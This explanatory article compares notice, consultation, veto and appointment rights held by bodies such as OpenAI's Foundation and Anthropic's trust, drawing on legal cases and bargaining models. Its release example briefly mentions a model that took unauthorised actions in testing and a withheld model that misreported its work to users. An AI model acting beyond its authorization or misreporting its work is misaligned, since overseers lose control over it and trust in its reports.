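# Veto Rights and Consultation Rights in the Mission-Protecting Governance of AI Companies

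## Mission bodies and the rights they can hold

A mission body is a foundation, trust or committee that holds powers over a company to protect the company's stated public purpose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each have one. Both say they build AI to benefit humanity, and both raise very large sums from investors who expect a return. A mission body exists for cases where the purpose and the return conflict. Its power in those cases depends on whether the company must inform it of a decision, consult it, or obtain its agreement.

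The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit, incorporated in 2015, that controls OpenAI Group, the for-profit company behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to halt a release.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in Anthropic but hold a special class of its stock. That stock lets them elect or remove a majority of the board, though they do not run the company day to day, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (November 2026).

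### One release, four rights

Suppose a company has finished a new model, which repeatedly took unauthorised actions during testing. The managers consider the fault tolerable and, with a competitor about to launch, want to release the model on the first of next month. The mission body would prefer them to wait.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorization and on how it reported its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from getting lazy when a task meets friction, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors. A model with a bad safety result can therefore also have an improvement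 that customers would pay for. OpenAI presented the decision as its own, which would leave a mission body with no release to block. The body's rights matter when managers decide to release a model despite such a result.

A notice right entitles the body to hear of a decision, before or after the company takes it. If the body has only this right, the managers need only tell it that a model is being released. The body can object, in private or in public, but it cannot stop the release. If the clause allows notice afterwards, customers may already be using the model when the body hears of it. The LTBT initially received the stronger form of this right. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes it as a right to advance notice of certain key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. (All three were Anthropic's outside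 counsel and drafted the arrangement.) Whether the release of one model is such an action would depend on the wording of the clause.

A consultation right obliges the company to ask for the body's view before it decides, early enough for the body to answer while the question is still open. The company may still decide against that view, for example by releasing a model the body wants held back. Anthropic's arrangements include a duty to consult, but the trustees owe it to the company's leaders. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive, and consider their views, on the appointment of new trustees, but the serving trustees make the appointment. Anthropic also describes the trust as advising the board and leadership, but a habit of giving advice is weaker than a consultation right, which exists only if the company has a duty to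 seek the advice.

If a body has a veto over an action, the company may not take that action without the body's consent. Lawyers also call this a consent, approval or blocking right. If the body refuses, or has not answered by the planned date, the company may not go ahead. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, for example, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's "prior written approval" to amend the part of its charter that states its mission.

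A power to order a halt resembles a consent right, but the two differ in what happens if the body does nothing. A company that needs the body's consent cannot release a model without it, whereas a body that can only order a halt must spot the problem and act before the launch, or the release goes ahead. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General includes both powers. In it, OpenAI promises its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "an effective approval right" over safety-related actions, and the agreement separately records the committee's authority to order measures up to halting a release.

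The remaining right is the appointment right, which lets the body elect or remove directors but gives it no direct power over this release. The managers need not tell the body about the model or wait for its response. If the body finds out, it can warn the directors that they may lose their seats, or replace them with directors who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on Anthropic's prospectus, the LTBT has no disclosed power to dismiss the chief executive directly and can act only through the directors it elects. These steps take time, and the model may launch on the first before the body can complete them.

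| Right | Must the company tell the body first? | Must it wait? | May it go ahead against a no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Only if the clause requires advance notice | Only if the clause sets a waiting period | Yes |
| Consultation | Yes, and it must ask for a view | Yes, until the body has answered or its time to answer has run out | Yes |
| Veto | Yes, and it must ask for consent | Yes, until the body consents | No |
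| Appointment | No | No | Yes, but the directors may lose their seats |

The table is not a ranking. A veto covers only the actions on its list, whereas directors decide everything from the research budget to who runs the company. A body that picks the directors can do little about a launch two weeks away, but over several years it may shape a company more than a body with a narrow veto. An appointment right also depends on somebody using it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, LessWrong contributor loops (2026) counted seven seats on Anthropic's board shortly before the listing, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

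The usefulness of a notice right also depends on how it is drafted. OpenAI's Foundation must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, and a notice that lacks the required information does not count as filed. The clause does not let the Attorney General block the change, but it gives him at least three weeks to ask questions, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and consider whether the law lets him intervene in some other way.

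The names that companies and journalists use are a poor guide to which right a body holds. A "protective provision" is a charter clause that gives one class of stock special rights over listed company actions, and an investor who asks for one usually means a veto. But when Anthropic first described the LTBT, it used the phrase for provisions that entitled the trust to notice. The word "block" is also ambiguous. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. That could mean that the trust holds a strict veto, or that directors it elected can vote a proposal down. The difference matters for the model in the example, because directors can vote for the release while the trustees oppose it.

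### Why founders wanted someone other than stockholders to answer to

A board of directors oversees a corporation and chooses its chief executive, who hires everyone else. Stockholders elect the directors, may remove them, and may sue them for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty when managing something on behalf of others. Directors owe that duty to the company and its stockholders as a whole, no matter who elected them, so a mission body can choose a director it trusts but cannot give that director orders.

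Anthropic based its case for a trust on stockholders' control over directors. Lawyers have long argued over whether the directors of an ordinary company may put customers or the public ahead of stockholders. Anthropic took no side, arguing that the answer hardly matters in practice. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and directors often receive part of their pay in stock, so directors are under pressure to favor stockholders whatever the law permits.

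Both companies took a first step away from this by using the public benefit corporation (PBC) form. The directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In the release example, this helps directors who want to wait. If a stockholder sues over the lost revenue, they can reply that the law required them to weigh public safety as well. The PBC form does much less to restrain directors who want to launch, since the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote and, as members of the public, no right to sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. Anthropic said it went further because the PBC form makes it lawful for directors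 to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to anyone for doing so.

The argument that AI companies in particular need more than this is based on externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal imposes on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic argued that the normal rules of corporate governance serve outsiders less well as externalities grow, and it expected AI's externalities to be unprecedentedly large, ranging from economic disruption to threats to humanity as a whole. Governments normally deal with such effects through regulation, but Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders saw no outside laws or norms constraining AI companies in the way that they constrain the makers of other powerful technologies.

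Anthropic's own argument was that purpose and profit would agree on most days, since commercial success pays for safety research, and that the trust was needed for extreme events. Some accountability to a body other than the stockholders follows fairly naturally from this, but a right to appoint directors does not obviously follow. Replacing directors works worst in rare emergencies, because the harm may come before the new board meets, and one could as easily conclude that the trust needed a veto over a short list of dangerous actions. The best reply is that the board knows the company and its models far better than part-time outsiders do. Anthropic said it expected the board to keep making the important decisions, with a majority of its members knowing that the trust could remove them.

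OpenAI, by contrast, began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit business, and the question in 2024 and 2025 was whether the nonprofit would keep control of that business. OpenAI initially proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of it, but changed course after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They had standing because a nonprofit has no stockholders. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

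The attorneys general also obtained a change in the directors' duties. On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, called this the most important of OpenAI's 20 concessions. The duty goes well beyond the balancing that a PBC normally requires, but it does not give a mission body any right of its own. In the release example, OpenAI Group's directors could conclude in good faith that launching serves the mission, and the duty alone would give the Foundation no way to stop them.

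### Rights in the charter and rights in a contract

A company can write a mission body's rights into two kinds of document. The first is the certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, which the company files with the state in order to exist. The charter creates the classes of stock and sets what the holders of each class may vote on. Because a class's voting rights need not match its economic stake, a body with almost no economic stake can control a board.

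Anthropic's five classes at the time of its listing show how far the two can separate. As NDTV Profit sets them out, Class A, for public investors, carries one vote per share. Class F gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose, but no economic rights. Class E gives other employees a vote on limited matters, again without economic rights. Class N, mainly for strategic business partners, has no general vote. Class T, the trust's class, elects a majority of the directors, generally votes on nothing else and has no economic rights. (The letters mean nothing outside their own charter. At OpenAI, Class N is the stock through which the Foundation exercises control.)

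The alternative is a contract between the company and the mission body, and both companies use one alongside a charter. Anthropic put the trust's appointment and notice rights in the charter and its access to information in a separate agreement. As Morley and colleagues describe it, that agreement lets the trustees request whatever information is reasonably appropriate to their purpose but lets the company withhold some things, such as customers' confidential information. The OpenAI Foundation's approval rights over matters such as a sale of the company last as long as it holds its Class N stock. The SSC's approval right over safety and security is the OpenAI right that bears most directly on releasing a model, and under the terms agreed with the California Attorney General, it is to come from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

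Whether a right sits in the charter or in a contract affects who can change it and what outsiders can find out. A charter amendment normally needs a vote of the board and then of the stockholders, while the parties to a contract can generally rewrite it whenever they agree. Anyone can obtain a Delaware company's charter, but a contract stays private unless someone publishes it or a regulator requires its disclosure. A charter can also depend on a contract. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required special approval for certain matters but left the list of those matters to an undisclosed agreement, so a reader could see that a veto existed but not what it covered. In the charter in force in early October 2026, loops found no clause that would let other stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not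 public.

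## What a duty to consult requires

Companies often promise consultation in a single phrase. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has provided for the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). This wording leaves open when the company must ask, what it must disclose, how long it must wait, whether it must respond to the advice, and what it may do afterwards. If the two sides disagree about any of these, a judge has to decide what "consult" meant.

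### The English test of a proper consultation

The clearest judicial answer comes from English public law, which governs how public authorities use their powers. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), parents challenged a London council's plans to reorganise its schools. Their barrister, Stephen Sedley, proposed four requirements for a proper consultation, and the judge accepted them:

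- The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for the proposals to let people consider them intelligently and respond.
- It must allow adequate time for that.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these criteria in 2014. They bind public authorities, whereas a court interpreting a company's contract would start from the contract's words. But a company and its mission body can write the criteria into a clause, and the criteria are a good list of what a bare promise to consult leaves out.

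In the earlier example, where managers want to release a model on the first of next month, the formative-stage requirement would let them come to the mission body with a firm preference. An English authority may consult on a single preferred option, provided it is still willing to change its mind. Managers would find it hard to show that willingness if they had already announced the launch date to customers. A contract can avoid this argument by tying the duty to consult to an event with a date, such as the day the safety results reach the chief executive.

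How much the managers must disclose is harder to settle in advance. The Supreme Court's 2014 case, *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council*, concerned a cut in the money that central government gave councils to reduce poorer residents' local tax. Haringey consulted residents on a scheme that passed the cut on to them. Its consultation document implied that there was no alternative, although the council could have raised the tax, spent less on services or drawn on its reserves. The court held the consultation unlawful because residents could not respond sensibly without knowing about those options and why the council had rejected them. By the same reasoning, a mission body would need to know not only the model's test results but also whether the managers had considered a later date or a release to a few vetted customers, and why they had decided against it. However, the Court of Appeal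 held in *Coughlan* (1999), a case about the closure of a nursing home, that consultation is not litigation and that an authority need not disclose all the advice it has received.

English judges have set no general minimum for adequate time, which depends on how complicated and urgent the matter is. This is a weakness if a company adopts the test without setting a minimum number of days, because the company picks the launch date and so creates much of the urgency.

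An English authority that consults must take the responses into account, but it has no general obligation to explain why it rejected them, so a judge who doubts that it paid attention has to look for evidence in its internal papers. Once it has considered the responses, it may reject them all. It must consult again only if it then wants to adopt something fundamentally different from what it consulted on. Under the same rule, an AI company's managers who had consulted on releasing a model to a hundred vetted customers would have to consult again before releasing it to everyone.

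If an authority consults badly, a court can quash the decision, but the authority may then consult properly and decide the same thing. The court may also leave the decision in place. In *Moseley* the judges declared the consultation unlawful but did not order Haringey to repeat it, because the scheme was by then in its second year.

### The removal of Ben & Jerry's chief executive

The best-documented recent dispute over a private consultation clause concerns Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000 through its American subsidiary Conopco. The merger agreement gave a largely independent board powers to protect the brand's social mission. Co-founder Ben Cohen attached the agreement to his declaration in an earlier lawsuit (Cohen (2022), in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*). Seven of the eleven directors were independent and chose their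 own successors. Unilever named one of the other four, and it could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

The agreement gave the board stronger powers on some subjects than on others. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. On new products, product standards, marketing content and use of the trademark, it could veto any action by the chief executive that a majority of directors reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. On the annual business plan, Unilever and the board had to consult each other in good faith and try to agree, but Unilever decided if they could not.

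The board had only a consultation right over the appointment, pay and removal of the chief executive. Conopco was to make these decisions, but only after it had consulted an advisory committee of the board in good faith and the committee had taken part in discussions. The reference to discussions suggests that an exchange of letters would not be enough. The wording sets no minimum period for consultation and lists no documents to be provided, and Unilever need not give reasons for rejecting the committee's advice. The committee was to consist of Cohen and his co-founder Jerry Greenfield for as long as they sat on the board. After that, the independent directors had to appoint its members, and if they had not yet done so, there might be nobody to consult when a decision arose.

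This left a gap in the board's stronger powers. The board could veto the chief executive's actions, and would seldom need to if the chief executive agreed with it. But Unilever could replace that chief executive after only consulting the board.

In March 2025 Unilever set out to replace Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever. The fullest account comes from the independent directors' side, in the Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). According to this brief, Unilever told the board on 3 March that it intended to replace Stever within days, although the board had not yet appointed the advisory committee. The brief says Unilever had been considering the removal for months but allowed four days for a response, and refused to hand over minutes, notes and other materials. It also alleges that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's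 ice-cream business, had told Stever a year earlier to fix his board, adding, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change."

Unilever's spokesperson, by contrast, said that the company had the right to make decisions about the chief executive after good faith consultation, and that it had repeatedly tried to engage the board and follow the correct process, according to City AM's *Unilever accused of ousting Ben and Jerry’s chief over activism*. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Unilever also complained that a confidential career conversation had become public, and said it hoped the board would still take part in the agreed process. According to the Foundation's brief, the defendants argued in court that they had tried to consult and that the directors had refused to engage.

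If the directors' allegations are true, Unilever failed at least three of the *Gunning* criteria, because it had already made up its mind, withheld the papers and allowed too little time. Both sides could still be partly right. Directors who believe the decision has already been made have little reason to join a discussion of it, and their absence lets the company say that it tried to consult them. A fixed consultation period and a standing committee would have prevented much of this dispute.

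The removal also shows how easily people mistake a consultation right for a veto. CBS News' *Ben & Jerry's claims Unilever unlawfully fired its CEO over political issues* described the merger agreement as preventing the unilateral removal of the chief executive, but it only prevents removal without consultation. If the directors had won on this point in time, they could have expected a proper discussion, but Unilever could still have dismissed Stever afterwards. The independent directors could not decide who ran the company, although Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who criticises arrangements of this kind, said that "basically these people could do whatever they wanted", as quoted by Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

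The parties showed they could write a stronger requirement in December 2022, when they settled the earlier lawsuit, over sales in Israel. They agreed that decisions implicating the social mission or brand integrity should be made "after consultation with and approval of" the independent board. The directors also rely on that settlement in the current case, but on Stever's removal they rely in their brief on the older clause, which specifically leaves the decision to Unilever.

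The case has so far been largely about who may sue. On 21 August 2026, the federal judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that the independent directors and the company's charitable foundation had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, as DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) explained. Claims over payments and the board's governance continue, mainly against Magnum, the ice-cream business that Unilever spun off in December 2025. The defendants had challenged the right to sue under the consultation clause, among others. The ruling therefore seems to have ended the claim over Stever without deciding whether four days can amount to good faith consultation.

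The directors were exposed to this because the independent board is not a party to the merger agreement. Ben & Jerry's is a party, but Unilever owned it and chose its chief executive. The directors argued that a promise is illusory if only the company that made it and the chief executive that company appoints can enforce it. This seems accurate as a description of the practical result. The drafters could have avoided this result in 2000 with one sentence giving the board the right to sue in its own name.

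A consultation right also depends on whether the people the company must consult stay in office. By January 2026, six of the board's eight members had gone, leaving two directors linked to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). New nine-year term limits, which Magnum applied retroactively, accounted for three of the departures, including that of the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The directors say this amounted to removing them without the written request that the agreement requires. Magnum says that it lawfully amended the company's bylaws, and it has accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The independent directors appoint the advisory committee, so a parent that can decide who sits on the board can also decide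 whom it will have to consult about the next chief executive.

### Dutch works councils and the one-month wait

Dutch law shows how far a legislature can strengthen consultation while leaving the decision with the company. The Works Councils Act requires a business with at least 50 people to have a works council elected by its employees. The council represents staff rather than the company's mission, but the Act specifies most of what the Ben & Jerry's clause left open.

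Article 25 gives the council the right to advise on major business decisions, such as a sale of control, a closure, a large investment or the introduction of important new technology. The employer must ask early enough for the advice to have a real influence on the decision. It must set out its reasons, the expected consequences for staff and what it plans to do about them, and it must meet the council at least once before the council advises. If the employer departs from the advice, it must explain why in writing and wait a month before carrying out the decision, unless the council lets it proceed sooner.

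The month gives the council time to appeal under Article 26 to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The judges consider whether the employer, weighing the interests involved, could not reasonably have made the decision, rather than whether they would have made it themselves. An employer that never asked for advice will normally lose on that ground alone. The council can also appeal if facts emerge that might have changed its advice, which gives employers a reason not to withhold bad news.

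If the council wins, the Chamber can order the employer to withdraw the decision and reverse its effects, but the order cannot infringe rights that outsiders have acquired in the meantime. This limit would matter a great deal for a model release, because a court can forbid a launch beforehand but can do little about a model that customers have already downloaded. The month's wait would therefore probably protect the public better than any later order.

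Article 27 adds a right of consent over a different set of subjects, mostly rules about how the employer treats its staff.

| | Advice (Article 25) | Consent (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical subjects | Sale of control, closure, major investment | Working hours, pay systems, workplace safety, staff monitoring |
| If the council objects | The employer may go ahead after giving reasons and waiting a month | The employer may not go ahead without a judge's permission |
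| Who has to go to court | The council | The employer |
| What the judge asks | Could the employer not reasonably have made this decision? | Was the refusal unreasonable, or do weighty business reasons require the measure? |
| If the employer skips the procedure | The Enterprise Chamber can order it to withdraw the decision | The decision is void if the council objects in writing within a month |

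Dutch works councils have a qualified veto over how employers monitor employees, but only a right to advise on the biggest business decisions, such as closing a factory. The two rights also differ in who carries the burden of a dispute. If an employer goes ahead against the council's advice, the council loses unless it contests the decision within a month, whereas an employer refused consent cannot act until it gets the refusal overturned.

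The Act gives the council even weaker rights over the appointment or dismissal of a director who runs the business, the question that divided Ben & Jerry's and Unilever. Article 30 entitles the council to advise on the decision, and the employer must again ask in time for the advice to have an influence. But the employer does not have to wait a month, and the council cannot appeal to the Enterprise Chamber. Legislators were willing to delay a factory closure, but they apparently did not want to leave a company with a chief executive whom its owners had decided to dismiss.

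An emergency does not necessarily suspend the right of advice. After the Dutch drugstore business DA Retailgroep went bankrupt, its works council complained that the trustee had sold the business without asking for its advice. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2017 that the Act in principle continues to apply in bankruptcy. A trustee need not ask for advice when selling assets and dismissing staff only to pay creditors, but may have to when selling the business so that it can carry on, with a prospect of saving jobs. An AI company that had promised to consult could make a similar plea of urgency when a competitor was about to launch, and if the clause had no express rule for emergencies, a judge would have to decide whether the company still had to consult.

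### Whether consultation is an empty right

A right to be consulted can do several useful things even if managers are free to ignore the advice. Sceptics consider such a right worthless, and they are correct in the extreme case where managers do not care what anyone thinks and the clause provides neither a waiting period nor a way to go to court. Managers can then hear the objections and release the model as planned.

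Disclosure is probably the most valuable part of a duty to consult. A mission body that has to give advice must first learn what it is advising on, and it can use that information elsewhere. Trustees who can elect directors but hear nothing about a model's test results have no particular reason to replace anyone. Consulting them on the model's release would give them a reason. This works only if the clause entitles the body to the relevant documents. The Ben & Jerry's directors asked for documents and, by their own account, did not get them. The most damaging material in that dispute, the alleged threats to Stever, appeared in the directors' court filings.

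Consultation also leaves a record. A director who votes for a release after reading a written warning cannot later claim that nobody had raised the risk, and a regulator investigating an accident would know which documents to request. The Dutch duty to give written reasons adds the company's side to the record, since managers must commit to an explanation that a judge may later read.

The first effect companies feel from a duty to consult is delay. In Gioino's article, Fried complained that having to win the agreement of Anthropic's trust or its directors "can throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Needing agreement is a stronger requirement than consultation, but a company that has to wait even a month could lose its lead over a competitor. That month also gives the mission body time to find an expert, talk to the directors or go to court. Unilever's four days would have allowed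 very little of this.

Whether a company faces consequences for ignoring advice depends on who finds out. Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The board could only advise. In 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the spring of 2022 Axon asked about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway and had begun writing a public report on the proposal.

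In early June, soon after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools to stop shooters. The board had never properly reviewed that plan, and members later said they had pleaded with the company before the announcement to pull back. Nine of them resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

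Under the English test, Axon had consulted on one proposal and announced a fundamentally different one. The board could not enforce that objection, so members resigned, which was the only sanction they had. It is hard to tell how much this achieved, because the school plan also drew heavy outside criticism and Smith announced the pause at about the same time as the resignations became public. Still, the public learned from the resignations that Axon's own advisers had opposed even the smaller trial. A mission body bound to secrecy could not have revealed its opposition, so its right to publish its advice may matter as much as its right to give it. Resignation also works only once, because the members who left could no longer object if Axon resumed the project, which it could do without anyone's consent.

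## How a power to block changes the bargaining

If Axon had needed its ethics board's consent, Smith would have had to work out what the board would accept before he announced anything. A veto has most of its effect at this stage. Managers who expect a refusal drop the proposal or soften it, and if they soften it, the mission body approves a plan that the managers would not otherwise have written. How far they soften it depends largely on the fallback outcome, which is what happens if the mission body refuses.

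### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) sets out the standard model of this kind of bargaining. It covers public spending in places where officials propose a budget and voters can only approve or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the agenda setter, and assume that a setter such as a school superintendent wants the largest budget that will pass. If voters reject the proposal, a legal rule outside the superintendent's control determines the fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the setter can get them to approve. For example, if rejecting the proposal would close the schools, voters will accept a budget well above the one they want.

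An AI company and its mission body can be in the same position, except that the company wants fewer safeguards, whereas the superintendent wanted more money. Suppose they disagree about how much to restrict the company's models, on a scale from 0 (no safeguards) to 15 (nobody outside the company may use them). The company's ideal is 2, the mission body's is 8, and each wants the result to be as close to its ideal as possible. If the body has only a consultation right and no new information for the managers, the company listens and then chooses 2.

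Now give the body a veto. The company proposes a level x. If the body consents, x applies, and if it refuses, the fallback level q applies. The body accepts any proposal that is at least as close to 8 as the fallback is:

|x − 8| ≤ |q − 8|

The veto holder accepts any level at least as close to 8 as q is, which means anything from 8 − |q − 8| to 8 + |q − 8|. The company picks the level in that range closest to 2, which is the larger of 2 and 8 − |q − 8|.

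| Fallback if the body refuses (q) | Levels the body would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 15 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 to 11 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 only | 8 |
| 10 | 6 to 10 | 6 |
| 14 | 2 to 14 | 2 |

A veto is most useful when its holder finds the result of refusing acceptable. When the fallback is 8, the body loses nothing by refusing, so the company has to offer exactly what the body wants. When the fallback is 1, the veto changes nothing, because refusing would leave even fewer safeguards than the company's own plan. The veto also changes nothing when the fallback is 14, because refusing would shut out nearly all users. The body wants the public to have useful models as well as safeguards, and on these assumptions it dislikes 14 exactly as much as 2.

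The body doesn't refuse a proposal in any row of the table, whether the veto gives it everything it wants or nothing. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence of whether a mission body is weak or managers are heeding it.

The result for a fallback of 14 assumes that the body objects to too much caution as strongly as to too little. A body set up to protect the public might well object less to too much. If each point below 8 troubled it twice as much as each point above, a fallback six points too strict would be as bad as a proposal three points too lax, so the company would have to offer 5 rather than 2.

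Romer and Rosenthal also concluded that voters may do better if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with having no service at all. They called this result seemingly perverse. Similarly, a mission body can gain more from a less drastic veto. If a refusal keeps a model from everyone (q = 15), the body in the example gets 2. If a refusal still lets the company serve a few vetted customers under safeguards at level 10, the body gets 6. On the example's assumptions, founders who want a strong veto would be mistaken to make a refusal as drastic as possible.

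### Who controls the fallback

Oregon later provided a test of whether the fallback matters in practice. Its school districts had a legal fallback based on what each had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year, and in many districts this amount was zero. From 1987 to 1990 the state instead guaranteed at least the previous year's spending if voters rejected the proposed budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "sharply limited" officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The evidence comes from school budgets in one state, and two of the three researchers had devised the theory. But the fallback actually changed, and the effect was the one they had predicted.

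A mission body's fallback if it refuses consent depends heavily on what the veto covers. If the OpenAI Foundation refuses to let OpenAI Group amend its mission, the existing mission stays in force, and a body that likes that mission loses nothing by refusing. A veto over emergency fundraising would be much harder to use, because a refusal could leave the company unable to pay for its computers. A body can also find that it cannot accept the consequences of its own decision, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did in November 2023 when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave.

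A company's managers can often alter the fallback, which the setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model cannot do. They might promise an AI model to large customers before asking for consent, or spend so much on a launch that cancelling it would endanger the company. If they move the fallback from 8 to 14, the result drops from 8 to 2, even though the veto clause is unchanged.

A veto clause can make it harder for managers to pressure the body that holds the veto. It can state what follows a refusal, for example that the previous model stays on sale under its existing safeguards, and it can forbid managers to make binding launch commitments before they have the body's consent. Neither term would prevent every kind of pressure, but without them managers have a good deal of freedom to decide how damaging a refusal will be.

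### When managers can believe advice

The example assumed that the body had nothing new to tell the managers, but often it will, perhaps because an outside expert has told it how dangerous a fault is. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants a somewhat different decision. The adviser in their model cannot prove what it says or enforce it, and its messages do not directly affect what either side gains or loses. Economists call this cheap talk.

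In the standard version, the uniform-quadratic case, the true danger θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the mission body knows it. The managers choose a level of safeguards, a, and want it to equal θ, while the body wants it to equal θ + b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between a and its ideal level. The bias b is the extra caution the body wants at every level of danger. It measures a disagreement about values that would remain even if both sides knew θ.

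If the managers believed every figure the body gave them, the body would overstate the danger by b to get the safeguards it wanted. The managers would expect this and discount the figure, and the body would then exaggerate further. The body therefore cannot credibly report exact figures, but it can sometimes credibly make vaguer statements. Suppose it says only "low" when the danger is below a level t and "high" when the danger is above it. The managers then choose the middle of the range they are told, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high".

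For the body to be honest, it must be indifferent between the two statements when the danger is exactly t. Its ideal at that point, t + b, must then lie halfway between the managers' two choices:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 1/2 − 2b

The body will sometimes say "low" only if the switching point is above 0, which requires b < 1/4. In an example from *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), b is 1/10. The adviser says "low" up to 0.3, and the decision-maker chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". Once b reaches 1/4, the managers know that the body would say "high" in any case, so even a statement this crude carries no information and they choose as if they had not asked.

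The company and the mission body in the veto example were six points apart on the scale from 0 to 15, more than the 3.75 points that correspond to a bias of 1/4. If that gap stayed the same whatever the facts were, the body's unsupported advice would be useless to the managers even when it was true and they badly needed it. With a veto and a fallback of 8, the body would still get 8, whether or not the managers believed its reasons.

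Closer interests make useful advice possible but do not guarantee it. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of this field, points out that communication can break down completely even between people who want the same thing. If the managers ignore all of the body's advice, the body has no reason to make it informative, and the managers are then right to ignore it.

This rather bleak account of consultation leaves out several things that make real advice more useful. It covers only claims that the managers cannot check. A mission body that hands over the record of a failed safety test gives them evidence they can assess without trusting its motives. The account also assumes that advisers give up nothing when they object, but nine members of Axon's board resigned, which made their objection more credible than another memo would have been.

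The figure of 1/4 applies only to a single exchange of clear messages. Blume and colleagues showed that some communication is possible up to a bias of 1/2 if messages sometimes go astray, because the decision-maker then reacts less strongly to each one. Repeated dealings matter more for a mission body, which will advise the same company for years. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines an adviser and a decision-maker who meet repeatedly and care a great deal about the future. Even when the bias is extremely large, the decision-maker's average loss can fall to about 0.017, compared with 0.083 with no information. That is the best case, and it depends on both sides having enough to lose from a breakdown in trust. Managers who expect to leave after a stock market listing, or trustees whose terms are about to end, may not have enough to lose.

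### What each side knows

The agenda-setter model also makes strong assumptions. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that it imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. For example, it assumes that the setter knows exactly what the other side will accept, so the company can leave the body no better off than if it had refused. If the fallback is 10 and the body prefers 8, the company offers 6, which is just as far from 8.

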